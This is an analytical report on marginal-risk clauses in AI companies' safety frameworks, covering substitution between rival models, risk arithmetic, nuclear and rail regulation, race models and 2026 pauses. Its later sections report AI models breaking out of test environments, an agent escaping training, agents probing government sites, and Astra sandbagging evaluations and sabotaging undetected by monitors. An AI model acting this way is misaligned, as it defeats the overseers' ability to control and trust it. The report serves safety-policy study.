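There is some disagreement about how easily criminals could use the best open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, argues that the largest ones need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. This is true of people who run or retrain such a model themselves, but outside companies also host these models, and using the hosted versions is cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and each successful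 attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. A hosting company could, however, keep records of what a criminal does or close the account.

Evidence of actual misuse is patchy. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. This shows that attackers use open AI tools for serious purposes, but not that they turned to them because a safer model had refused to help, as the argument from futility assumes.

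A company also would not be able to use download counts to verify that a rival's release has changed the risk. A determined attacker needs only one download, and people can share copies without anyone counting them.

Finally, a company has to establish that the change in risk will last. This is easiest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". But the danger from a particular model can decline while it remains available. For example, the Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 built will stop working on each computer that installs the update, and AISI describes the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. If defenders use that time well, an open-weight model may turn out to be less dangerous than it looked in tests, and the company's own safeguard may again prevent a large share of the remaining attacks.

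A rival with a closed model can fix its safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, perhaps within weeks. If a company spends a month verifying the rival's weakness and another month changing its own service, the problem might be gone by the time it finishes. The company would need to check again just before making the change and at regular intervals afterwards.

### The least evidence that would be enough

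The table sets out what a company should have at a minimum before it claims that a rival has changed the risk.

| What the company claims | If the rival's model is open-weight | If the rival's model is closed |
|---|---|---|
| It crosses the same threshold | The company's own tests of the downloaded model, without refusals, showing that it can do what makes the company's model dangerous | The same tests with the rival's cooperation, or repeated success at the dangerous task through the public service |
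| Its safeguards are weaker in effect | Proof that people can remove its refusals cheaply, and a measurement of how much misuse the company's own safeguards stop | The same attacks on both services, continued for long enough to reveal bans and delayed monitoring |
| Dangerous people can and do use it | A realistic estimate of the cost and skill needed, and documented misuse in the same area | Documented misuse that the rival failed to stop |
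| The change will last | The published weights, and evidence that defenders have not yet dealt with the danger | A fresh check just before the change, a warning to the rival that it has ignored, and a date for the next check |

Outside bodies could already provide some of this. AISI and CAISI can measure an open-weight model's hacking ability within days or weeks of its release, and can show how little its safeguards achieve. They could probably do similar work in biology, but it would take longer because they would have to test whether a model's answers help people do real laboratory work. For a closed model, they would need the developer's cooperation. Nobody currently seems able to reliably measure how many dangerous people use a particular model, though security companies that investigate attacks can document individual cases.

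Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably the best available candidate for a release that has verifiably changed the risk. A company whose own model was no better at hacking than Mythos 5 could cite AISI's December results as good evidence that a comparably capable model was permanently available with almost no working safeguards. The company would still have to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro crossed the threshold in its own policy, because AISI compared the two models with each other rather than with any company's policy. It would also need evidence that attackers were using Kimi K3.1 Pro. The claim would cover only hacking, and only models at about the level Anthropic had reached in June.

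## Whether a company can show that the risk of severe harm would not rise

Even if a company proves that Kimi K3.1 Pro has changed the risk from hacking, lowering its own safeguard could still do harm by allowing attacks that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI's clause therefore also requires the company to assess that lowering the safeguard does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". That assessment depends mostly on what attackers would have done if the company had kept the safeguard.

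### How much the total risk would rise

Let *r* be the chance that someone carries out a severe attack with the rival's model in a given year. Let *s* be the same chance for the company's model with the safeguard in place, and *t* the chance after the company lowers the safeguard. Assume for now that an attack with one model doesn't change the chance of an attack with the other.

A year passes without a severe attack only if neither model leads to one. While the company keeps its safeguard, the chance of such a year is (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*), so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*). After the relaxation, it is 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *t*). The total risk therefore rises by:

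(1 − *r*)(*t* − *s*)

For example, if *r* is 2%, *s* is 0.2% and *t* is 1%, the total rises from 2.196% to 2.98%, which makes a severe attack about 36% more likely.

In this example, the rival's release barely reduces the harm added by the relaxation. Without that release, the relaxation would have added 0.8 points instead of 0.784. The rival's model would halve the increase only if *r* were 50%, which would mean a severe attack roughly every other year.

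Now take the opposite case, in which everyone who attacks with the company's model after the relaxation would otherwise have carried out the same attack with the rival's. The relaxation then only moves attacks from one model to the other, and the total stays at 2.196%. (The formula no longer applies, because it treats *r* as fixed, and here *r* falls as *t* rises.)

Real situations probably fall between these cases. The table shows roughly how the same invented numbers change with the degree of substitution, which is the share of the extra attacks that would have happened anyway through the rival's model.

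| Share of extra attacks that would have happened anyway | Total yearly risk after the relaxation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98% | 36% |
| Half | 2.59% | 18% |
| 90% | 2.27% | 4% |
| All | 2.196% | None |

Whether the risk would rise therefore depends on how complete substitution is. A company that calls its safeguard futile is assuming that substitution is nearly complete, and it needs evidence for that.

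The company also needs to decide what it means by overall risk. If the rival's model were so dangerous that *r* was 90%, an independent relaxation would add only 0.08 points to the chance of at least one attack, because there would almost certainly be one anyway. But the expected number of attacks would rise by as much as before, and a second attack would kill people too. A company that measures overall risk as expected harm will avoid underestimating the effect of its relaxation.

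### Which harms the rival's model would cause anyway

Williams and colleagues argue that whether the total risk of severe harm would rise depends on the type of risk. Substitution, where people use one model in place of the other, is most plausible for deliberate misuse. But even if the two models are equally capable, they think the total risk would stay the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

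They question whether attackers would know that a more dangerous model exists. Some may not, and may keep using a famous one. A company with hundreds of millions of users could therefore do more harm by relaxing its safety requirements than an obscure developer with an equally capable model. The company's public acknowledgement might make things slightly worse by telling attackers that both models can now help them.

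Switching is probably easy in most cases, according to Williams and colleagues, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be difficult. Money is seldom the obstacle, since long hacking attempts with hosted open-weight models cost under $50 in AISI's tests. Skill and persistence may matter more. A professional criminal group could probably switch in an afternoon, while an amateur might give up after a few refusals. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns people with only basic technical training, so the people that safeguard is meant to stop might be less likely to switch.

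Williams and colleagues think attackers would probably gain something from using two models together. In another invented example, an attack has two steps, finding a flaw and then building a tool to exploit it. The rival's model finds the flaw 80% of the time and builds the tool 5% of the time, and the company's model has the reverse success rates. Either model alone completes the attack 4% of the time, but an attacker who used each model for the step it does best would succeed 64% of the time. A company that compared only the two models' 4% totals would wrongly conclude that its own model added nothing.

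In that situation, the rival's release makes the company's safeguard more valuable. Before the release, removing the safeguard would have allowed attacks that succeed 4% of the time. After the release, removing it would raise the success rate from 4% to 64%. Real models do have uneven strengths. GLM-5.3, for example, was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding known vulnerabilities but much worse at turning flaws into attacks, so a criminal using it would gain most from help with that harder step.

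Accidents are different because their number grows with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues give the examples of a model that offers bad health advice, assists a suicide attempt, or worsens a user's mental illness. If a company with 100 million users removes a safeguard that prevents one serious injury per million users, about 100 more of them will be hurt, whatever happens to the rival's customers. Safeguards might annoy some users so much that they leave for the rival's more dangerous product, but the company would have to show that keeping those users would prevent more harm than relaxing the safeguards would cause. Williams and colleagues add that structural risks, which come from the way AI changes institutions and incentives, might also grow as more companies deploy risky models.

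Theft of a model's weights is the clearest case of substitution if the rival's model is open-weight and just as capable. But the company's newest model is usually months ahead of the open ones, and a thief might want it for that reason. Substitution is much weaker if the rival's model is closed but badly guarded. A spy may have an accomplice at only one of the two companies, so a second badly guarded model gives spies another chance to steal one.

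A rival's risky model does not reduce the risk that a company's own model will act against its developer's wishes. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and a second such model could double that chance. Two escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code and strategies.

### When several developers could each cause a catastrophe

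A possible exception is when other developers are already very likely to cause a catastrophe that nobody could survive, since one more dangerous project cannot then add much to the risk. A commenter on Krueger's blog post about marginal risk worked through such a case.

The commenter imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI that could kill everyone. The first developer to build one decides the outcome. There is a 10% chance that its AI is aligned well enough, in which case that AI protects the world from later, worse ones. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 99.2%. Multiplying that by the 90% chance that the first one is not aligned well enough gives an 89.28% chance of doom. With only two developers, the chance of doom is 86.4%.

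The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points. The total risk would be 72% with a single developer, so most of the danger is present before any others join. Krueger had suggested that one developer's marginal risk would be roughly the total divided by the number of developers, or about 30 points here. He conceded that this was too naive when the risks are so large.

The calculation treats the developers' chances of success as independent, but Krueger pointed out that their risks are correlated because they use similar technology. Correlation can make a developer's marginal risk even smaller. If all three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of doom would be 72% with one developer or with three. The third would add no risk, even though it would be building something very likely to kill everyone.

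The commenter also acknowledged leaving out coordination. One of the three developers would lower the chance of doom by 2.88 points if it stopped alone, while an agreement by all three to stop would remove the entire 89.28% chance. A developer that carries on may make such an agreement less likely, an effect not included in its marginal risk of 2.88 points.

This example is about whether to build the AI at all, and it gives much less support to lowering a safety measure. Suppose one of the three developers drops a precaution, and its chance of aligning its AI falls from 10% to 5%. Each developer is equally likely to be first, so the chance that the first AI is aligned falls to about 8.3%, and the chance of doom rises by about 1.65 percentage points to 90.9%. That increase is more than half of what the developer adds to the chance of doom by taking part.

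Under the same assumptions, a developer would reduce the overall danger by taking part in the race if its chance of aligning its AI were above about 19%, nearly twice that of the others. This is a numerical version of Anthropic's argument for staying in the race. A company that makes this argument has a strong reason to keep its safety measures, because the argument works only if the company is much safer than its rivals.

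### How risk models estimate the numbers

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a way to estimate quantities like *r*, *s* and *t*. Analysts divide a danger into scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method. For each scenario, they multiply the frequency of attempted attacks by the chance that every step succeeds and by the harm that results. The aim is to support statements such as "there is an X% chance that yearly damage exceeds $Y".

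Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, starting with attackers who use little or no AI.

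They then estimated how AI would change these figures. For a scenario about ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, they asked nine cybersecurity experts to imagine that attackers had a model able to complete certain tasks from two hacking benchmarks. For each figure, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. A computer simulation drew repeatedly from the ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

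This takes a lot of work. With ten factors and five tasks for each benchmark, each expert had to make about 50 estimates for a single scenario, so Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts for the other eight scenarios. They estimated that the best AI of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated damage fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had.

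The results were very uncertain. Murray and colleagues could compare human experts with simulated ones on the ransomware scenario, and there the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, when they imagined a more capable model. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

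If two reasonable ways of filling in a risk model can give estimates that differ tenfold, a company would struggle to use it to rule out a 36% increase. Some errors would cancel out, however. If the company assumed ten times too many ransomware groups, it would overstate the risk both before and after it relaxed its requirements, but the ratio between the two estimates could still be about right.

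The ratio depends on substitution, which this kind of risk model does not yet cover. Murray and colleagues compared attackers who had little or no AI with attackers who had unrestricted access to the best AI. A company would need to compare attackers who have one poorly protected AI model with attackers who have two. Any of the four factors could change. For example, new people might attempt attacks because a famous assistant would help them, or attackers might succeed more often by combining models.

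There is also little data for correcting the estimates. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation or never notice it. The methodology paper notes that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI in general. For biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. At the usual 95% confidence level, twenty years without an attack would still be compatible with about a 14% chance of one each year.

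The effect of the company's own safeguard is easier to test, but a refusal rate doesn't measure the share of attackers the safeguard stops, because an attacker may try more than once. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it. If an attacker could make ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Monitoring might lead the company to ban the attacker before an attempt succeeds. To estimate *s* and *t*, the company would have to test its safeguards together against people who keep trying.

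### Why "meaningfully" has no number

Even with a perfect estimate, a company would need a limit to compare it with, and OpenAI has not published one.

No other company has solved this problem either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI scored 10% on that criterion. Meta scored highest for defining its risk tolerance overall, at 22%. No company documented how it chose its limits.

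The assessment found two other gaps that would make it hard to justify lowering safety requirements. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in outside risk, such as changes in what attackers can do. A company would need this information to estimate *r*. None had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The scores cover only what the companies have published, so some may have better figures internally, but outsiders can't hold a company to limits it hasn't disclosed.

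The numbers are missing partly because companies built their frameworks around capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability thresholds stand in for risk and do not express it as the likelihood and severity of harm. Capability thresholds are a reasonable way to decide when to add a safeguard, since a company can act as soon as its model crosses one, but they are much less useful for deciding when to remove a safeguard. A company that learns a rival's model has crossed the same threshold still doesn't know how much harm either model will do.

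*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a possible numerical limit, under which a company would promise that its model will not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. In 2024, the paper recommended using such limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and never as the sole basis for a decision, because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable. It also warned that a limit might encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A company that already wanted to relax its requirements would have a particularly strong incentive to do so.

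The limit needs to be in percentage points, because a relative limit would let a company add more risk when its rival's model is more dangerous. In the example with independent routes, the relaxation made an attack 36% more likely. If the rival's model were ten times as dangerous, with *r* at 20%, the same relaxation would make an attack only about 3% more likely. The company would add almost as much risk as before (0.64 percentage points instead of 0.784), but it could easily describe the increase as negligible.

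*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitoring system that would continually estimate an AI system's risk from its behaviour, but someone would still have to specify how to measure harm and how much risk is acceptable.

### How nuclear and rail regulators test a change

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, uses numerical measures for a similar question. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), covers plant owners who want to change the terms on which the NRC licensed their plant. The main measure is the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core.

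| Calculated increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, normally without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

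Core damage doesn't always release much radiation, so the NRC also limits the chance of a large release early in an accident. Each of these limits is ten times stricter than the corresponding limit on core damage. The NRC describes all the limits as approximate and examines a request more closely the nearer it comes to one of them. The limits may change, because *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* is part of a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations.

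The relaxation in the invented example raised the annual risk of severe harm by 0.784 percentage points, nearly 800 times the largest increase in core-damage risk that the NRC would normally consider. The two harms differ and the AI numbers are made up, so the comparison can't be used to judge any real model. It does show how small an increase may have to be before a regulator of a dangerous industry will consider it.

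The NRC also becomes less willing to accept an increase as the existing risk rises. If a plant's total risk may be considerably above 1 in 10,000, the NRC wants the owner to look for ways to reduce it, even if the proposed increase is tiny. Under a marginal-risk clause, by contrast, a company cites the high existing risk as its reason for asking to do less. The comparison isn't exact, because the NRC looks at the total risk from one plant, which its owner can reduce, whereas an AI company can't make a rival's model safer. Still, the NRC's approach suggests that a high existing risk is a poor reason to be less strict about adding to it.

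A plant owner can't rely on the calculation alone, either. The NRC expects several layers of defence to remain effective after a change, and the change must not significantly weaken protection against a single cause that could disable several systems at once. An AI company could apply the same test to its safeguards. If it stops training a model to refuse certain requests and relies on monitoring conversations instead, it should check whether a single new trick could defeat the monitoring.

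European railways take a different approach, and the GAMAB principle is one example. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a 2012 French decree that requires any change to the national rail network to leave its overall safety "at least equivalent" to what it was before. Like OpenAI's condition, the decree concerns the total risk, but it makes no exception for increases too small to be meaningful.

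European Union rules let a railway company justify a change by comparing it with an existing system. That system must have proved acceptably safe in use, must still qualify for approval today, and must do a similar job in similar conditions. A rival's poorly protected AI model would not meet these requirements. According to ERA, the EU's railway agency, the rules also set criteria for the body that checks the company's risk assessment.

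A railway company can instead calculate the risk directly. For automatic trains, *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) gives probability limits of one in ten million for an accident that kills one person and one in a billion for one that kills more. The calculation requires information about the timetable, brakes, route, likelihood of obstacles and number of passengers. Both methods also require data on how well the train detects and predicts collisions in all relevant conditions.

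AI companies have no equivalent of the risk estimates used for nuclear plants. Core-damage accidents are too rare to give a reliable rate, so nuclear engineers estimate the risk from data such as equipment failure rates and human error. The NRC accepts that they can't explicitly calculate some contributions to that risk, such as the effect of an organisation's performance. An AI company can similarly measure some parts of its system, including how often its filters fail. But unlike equipment failures, filter failures depend on attackers, who look for new ways around a filter and can choose another model if they don't find one. Developers also replace their models every few months, so they have little time to build up a record for any of them.

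### What a company could test now

A company could avoid the problem of substitution by assuming that no substitution occurs. If it can show that lowering the safeguard would add almost no attacks even under that assumption, the change is safe whatever one assumes about the rival. This might be true of a filter that blocks almost nothing but harmless questions. But this argument would hold even if the rival had released nothing, so the company would be removing an unnecessary safeguard and would not need a marginal-risk clause.

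If the company's case depends on the rival, it could test part of it with an experiment. It would recruit people with roughly the skills of likely attackers and give them harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. One group would have only the rival's model, and the other would also have the company's model with the safeguard lowered. If both groups did equally well, the company would have decent evidence that its model adds little for someone who already has the rival's.

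Such a trial would measure the benefit of combining models and, if the participants had to set up the rival's model themselves, the difficulty of switching to it. The company would have to choose tasks hard enough to reveal a difference and recruit enough people to detect a small one. It still would not learn how many attackers have never heard of the rival's model, or how many people would attempt an attack only if a familiar assistant agreed to help.

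## Whether permission to relax lowers standards across the industry

A trial like this would show a company what happens when it alone lowers a safeguard. But several other companies also take rivals' models into account, so they might respond by lowering their own safeguards.

Williams and colleagues worry that standards could erode suddenly, if one careless developer leads many companies to lower their safeguards at once. Standards could also erode gradually, if each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody adds the increases up.

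### One careless release

In October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred to rivals' models in some way. Anthropic has since dropped its clause, which leaves about five. A single dangerous and poorly protected model could give all five a reason to relax in the same month. Suppose each estimates that lowering its own safeguard would raise the yearly risk of severe harm by 3%, and considers this too small to be meaningful. If the estimates are correct and the increases simply add up, the risk rises by 15%, and no one has decided whether that is acceptable.

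One company's mistake could also lower standards across the industry. Suppose company A wrongly concludes that a rival's model is dangerous and badly protected, and weakens its own safeguards in response. Company B could then correctly conclude that A's model is dangerous and has become less protected, which would allow B to relax its safeguards too.

A company can start a decline in standards across the industry even when it isn't responding to a rival. Meta's 2025 framework let it weigh benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. Williams and colleagues think this may incline Meta to release models with fewer safeguards, and companies that compare themselves with Meta might then reduce their own safeguards.

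There is some evidence against a rapid cascade. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are both strong hacking models that anyone can download, and no company has announced relaxing a safeguard because of either. But both are months behind the best closed models, so they may not have given the leading companies much of an excuse to relax. A company whose framework works like Microsoft's would also have had nothing to announce.

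### Many small increases

Standards can erode gradually even if no single release is careless. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the risk by up to 5% compared with the situation just before its release. After 20 models that each used the full 5%, the risk would be 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65 times what it was at the start. Six companies that each released such a model every three or four months would reach that level in about a year without breaking the rule. The increases also grow, because each 5% applies to a larger total. The twentieth model alone would add about 12.6% of the original risk.

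In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen fear this kind of growth if developers shift from pre-AI to post-AI baselines. If each model in the example is slightly more dangerous than the last, a pre-AI baseline reveals the problem by the second model, which adds 10.25% to the original risk and therefore needs a safeguard.

A pre-AI baseline helps less when the models cause separate harms. Twenty models that each add 5% of the original risk would all pass individually, and together they would double it. Only a limit on the total would prevent that. (Both calculations also assume that nothing else reduces the risk in the meantime, such as better defences against hacking.)

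Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies are inconsistent about baselines. This matters because a company can move to a post-AI baseline without changing a word of its policy. Under Amazon's 2025 framework, the test was whether a model gave people more help than "existing tools". A few years ago those tools were mostly search engines and textbooks, but now they could include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would make Amazon's threshold much easier to stay under.

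Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about what drives the risk. They also want developers to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which is much harder because no developer controls the total. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum has also warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", and has suggested that common practices across the industry might help.

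### What "more protective than the rival" prevents

OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the developer it is responding to. A hypothetical example shows how much this would help if several companies made the same promise.

Companies A, B and C have equally dangerous models and all follow OpenAI's rule. Their safeguards stop 95%, 90% and 85% of serious attempts at misuse. Then D, a newcomer with no such rule, releases a comparable model whose safeguards stop only 40%. Later another newcomer, E, releases one whose safeguards stop 5%. The table shows how far the rule would let A, B and C lower their safeguards.

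| Company | At the start | After D's release | After E's release | After E's release, with a fixed floor of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 43% | 8% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 42% | 7% | 80% |
| C | 85% | 41% | 6% | 80% |

A, B and C obey the rule throughout and keep their original order. But the lowest safety standard the rule allows them depends on the market's weakest developer, which never agreed to the rule.

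Without the newcomers, the rule would have worked much better. C would have had no weaker company to cite and would have stayed at 85%, and A and B would have had to stay above that.

Safeguards could also stay weaker after the model that prompted the change is gone. Suppose D withdraws its model before E arrives. OpenAI's clause doesn't require a company to restore its safeguards, and A could now justify its 43% by pointing to B and C, so only C would have no riskier rival left to cite.

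OpenAI also requires that the overall risk not meaningfully increase, which ought to stop the companies long before they reach 8%. But that requirement depends on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably, whereas a company can quite easily show that it is more protective than E.

A fixed floor is a level of protection that a company keeps whatever its rivals do. In the example, a floor of 80% reduces the share of attempts that get past A's safeguards after E's release from 92% to 20%. A could still drop expensive protection above the floor if a rival had made that protection futile.

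The floor would have some of the drawbacks of a fixed rule, because A would keep paying for an 80% safeguard while attackers could turn to E. Its level would also matter, since a floor of 7% would change almost nothing and one of 94% would leave hardly any room to relax. A company could set the level against a pre-AI baseline, choosing enough protection to keep the risk its model adds, compared with the tools of 2021, within a fixed limit. It could still lower its floor later, even under California's law, which requires companies to comply with their own frameworks but doesn't set a common minimum.

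### A model of a technology race

The table assumes that companies relax their safety requirements whenever they can. Whether they would want to depends partly on how much those requirements slow them down and how badly they want to win.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) examines this question with a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

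A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only with a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. In a close race, the chance of disaster is:

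1 − Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 40%, and if enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. Extra teams increase the danger because they make a narrow lead more likely. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

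Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger tends to grow when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is a problem for a marginal-risk clause, which requires a company to learn as much as it can about its rivals. However, the teams in the model learn only who is ahead, while real companies could also learn about each other's safeguards, which might reassure them.

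The model is highly simplified, with one race, one winner and a single choice of safety level for each team. Later work found more room for cooperation. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) had teams compete over many rounds. Reckless teams came to dominate when a decisive victory was near, but teams that copied each other's behaviour could keep one another safe when it was distant. A company that copied its rivals would have to raise its safeguards again when they raised theirs, which OpenAI's clause doesn't require. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other and lose little when one of them doesn't cooperate.

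### Whether a company that never adjusts makes things worse

The race model can also represent the best argument for adjusting, which is that a careful company may otherwise lose its lead to a careless one. Suppose the lead is again 0.3 and the enmity 1, and the leader insists on full safety. If the runner-up fears a disaster as much as the leader does, it will overtake the leader with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster will then be about 30%, lower than the 70% it would have been if the leader had competed.

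Now suppose the runner-up doesn't believe in the danger and takes no precautions. If the leader insists on full safety, the runner-up wins and disaster is certain. If the leader cuts its own safety to just under 0.3, it wins and the chance of disaster is about 70%, which is terrible but better than certain disaster.

Real companies don't choose between numbers like these, but the two cases suggest that the argument for adjusting depends on whether the rival is reckless or just somewhat less careful. A company in a race will obviously be tempted to judge its rivals reckless. The argument also applies only to precautions that slow a company down, and a biology filter on a released model hardly does.

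A company that keeps high standards might also raise everyone else's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could lead to a race to the bottom, and described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. His second essay explains one way this works. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

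Amodei has presumably seen this happen, but he has an interest in believing it, and he describes a pattern rather than measuring an effect. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi who criticised Anthropic's rewrite, responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His main objection is that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. If so, a careful company loses less influence by falling behind than Anthropic's argument implies.

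Companies can copy each other's exceptions as well as their good practices. Anthropic introduced its marginal-risk clause in October 2024. Within about six months, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had all published frameworks that referred, at least implicitly, to rivals' models. Some may have had the idea independently, but the timing doesn't suggest that companies influence each other only towards stricter standards.

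### OpenAI's slowdown and the release of Astra

OpenAI's behavior in the summer of 2026 gives some evidence of how a company acts when its safety requirements hinder its work. After its model broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra.

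The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development in this situation until it had specified safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. It published stricter controls, including isolated test environments and encryption of the model's weights, and paused the activities that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a slowdown that the framework required.

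OpenAI could say that it followed the rule, because it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical and it specified controls on the day it announced that Astra might be. But the rule seems intended to make the company stop and decide what would be safe enough before it continued. OpenAI instead raised its requirements over several weeks while some of the work went on, and it set them out in blog posts without revising the framework. This approach is more lenient than the 2025 wording suggests, and OpenAI adopted it without citing any rival.

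On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, only 27 days after the first warning.

The delay did produce some improvements. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave a model very hard hacking tasks, and the model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break in during 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried.

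However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the company's internal monitors missed. OpenAI says Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than the older model, but the company released its first Critical model knowing that monitoring, one of its main safeguards, had become less reliable.

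OpenAI slowed down while its main competitor, Anthropic, did not. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. If companies always matched their least cautious rival, OpenAI would probably have carried on too. But Anthropic claimed that its safeguards were adequate, so OpenAI was not facing an openly careless rival. The slowdown was also partial, as Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

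### The later pauses

In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI later said that the pause followed an agent's escape from a training environment and came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but it did not put a figure on that cost.

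OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The US government wasn't forcing it to stop, since President Trump had said the country would not be "putting on brakes". But lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI had just been through several embarrassing incidents. It could have paused to reduce the danger, to protect its reputation, or to discourage regulation, and outsiders can't tell which from the pause alone.

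Anthropic's latest pause covers training as well as releases. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January. He says that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models.

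Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a little under half the 93 days that, by Raschka's measure, separated the best open-weight model from the best closed ones in early December. Anthropic, which had the best public model at the time, therefore seems willing to give up a real part of its lead for safety.

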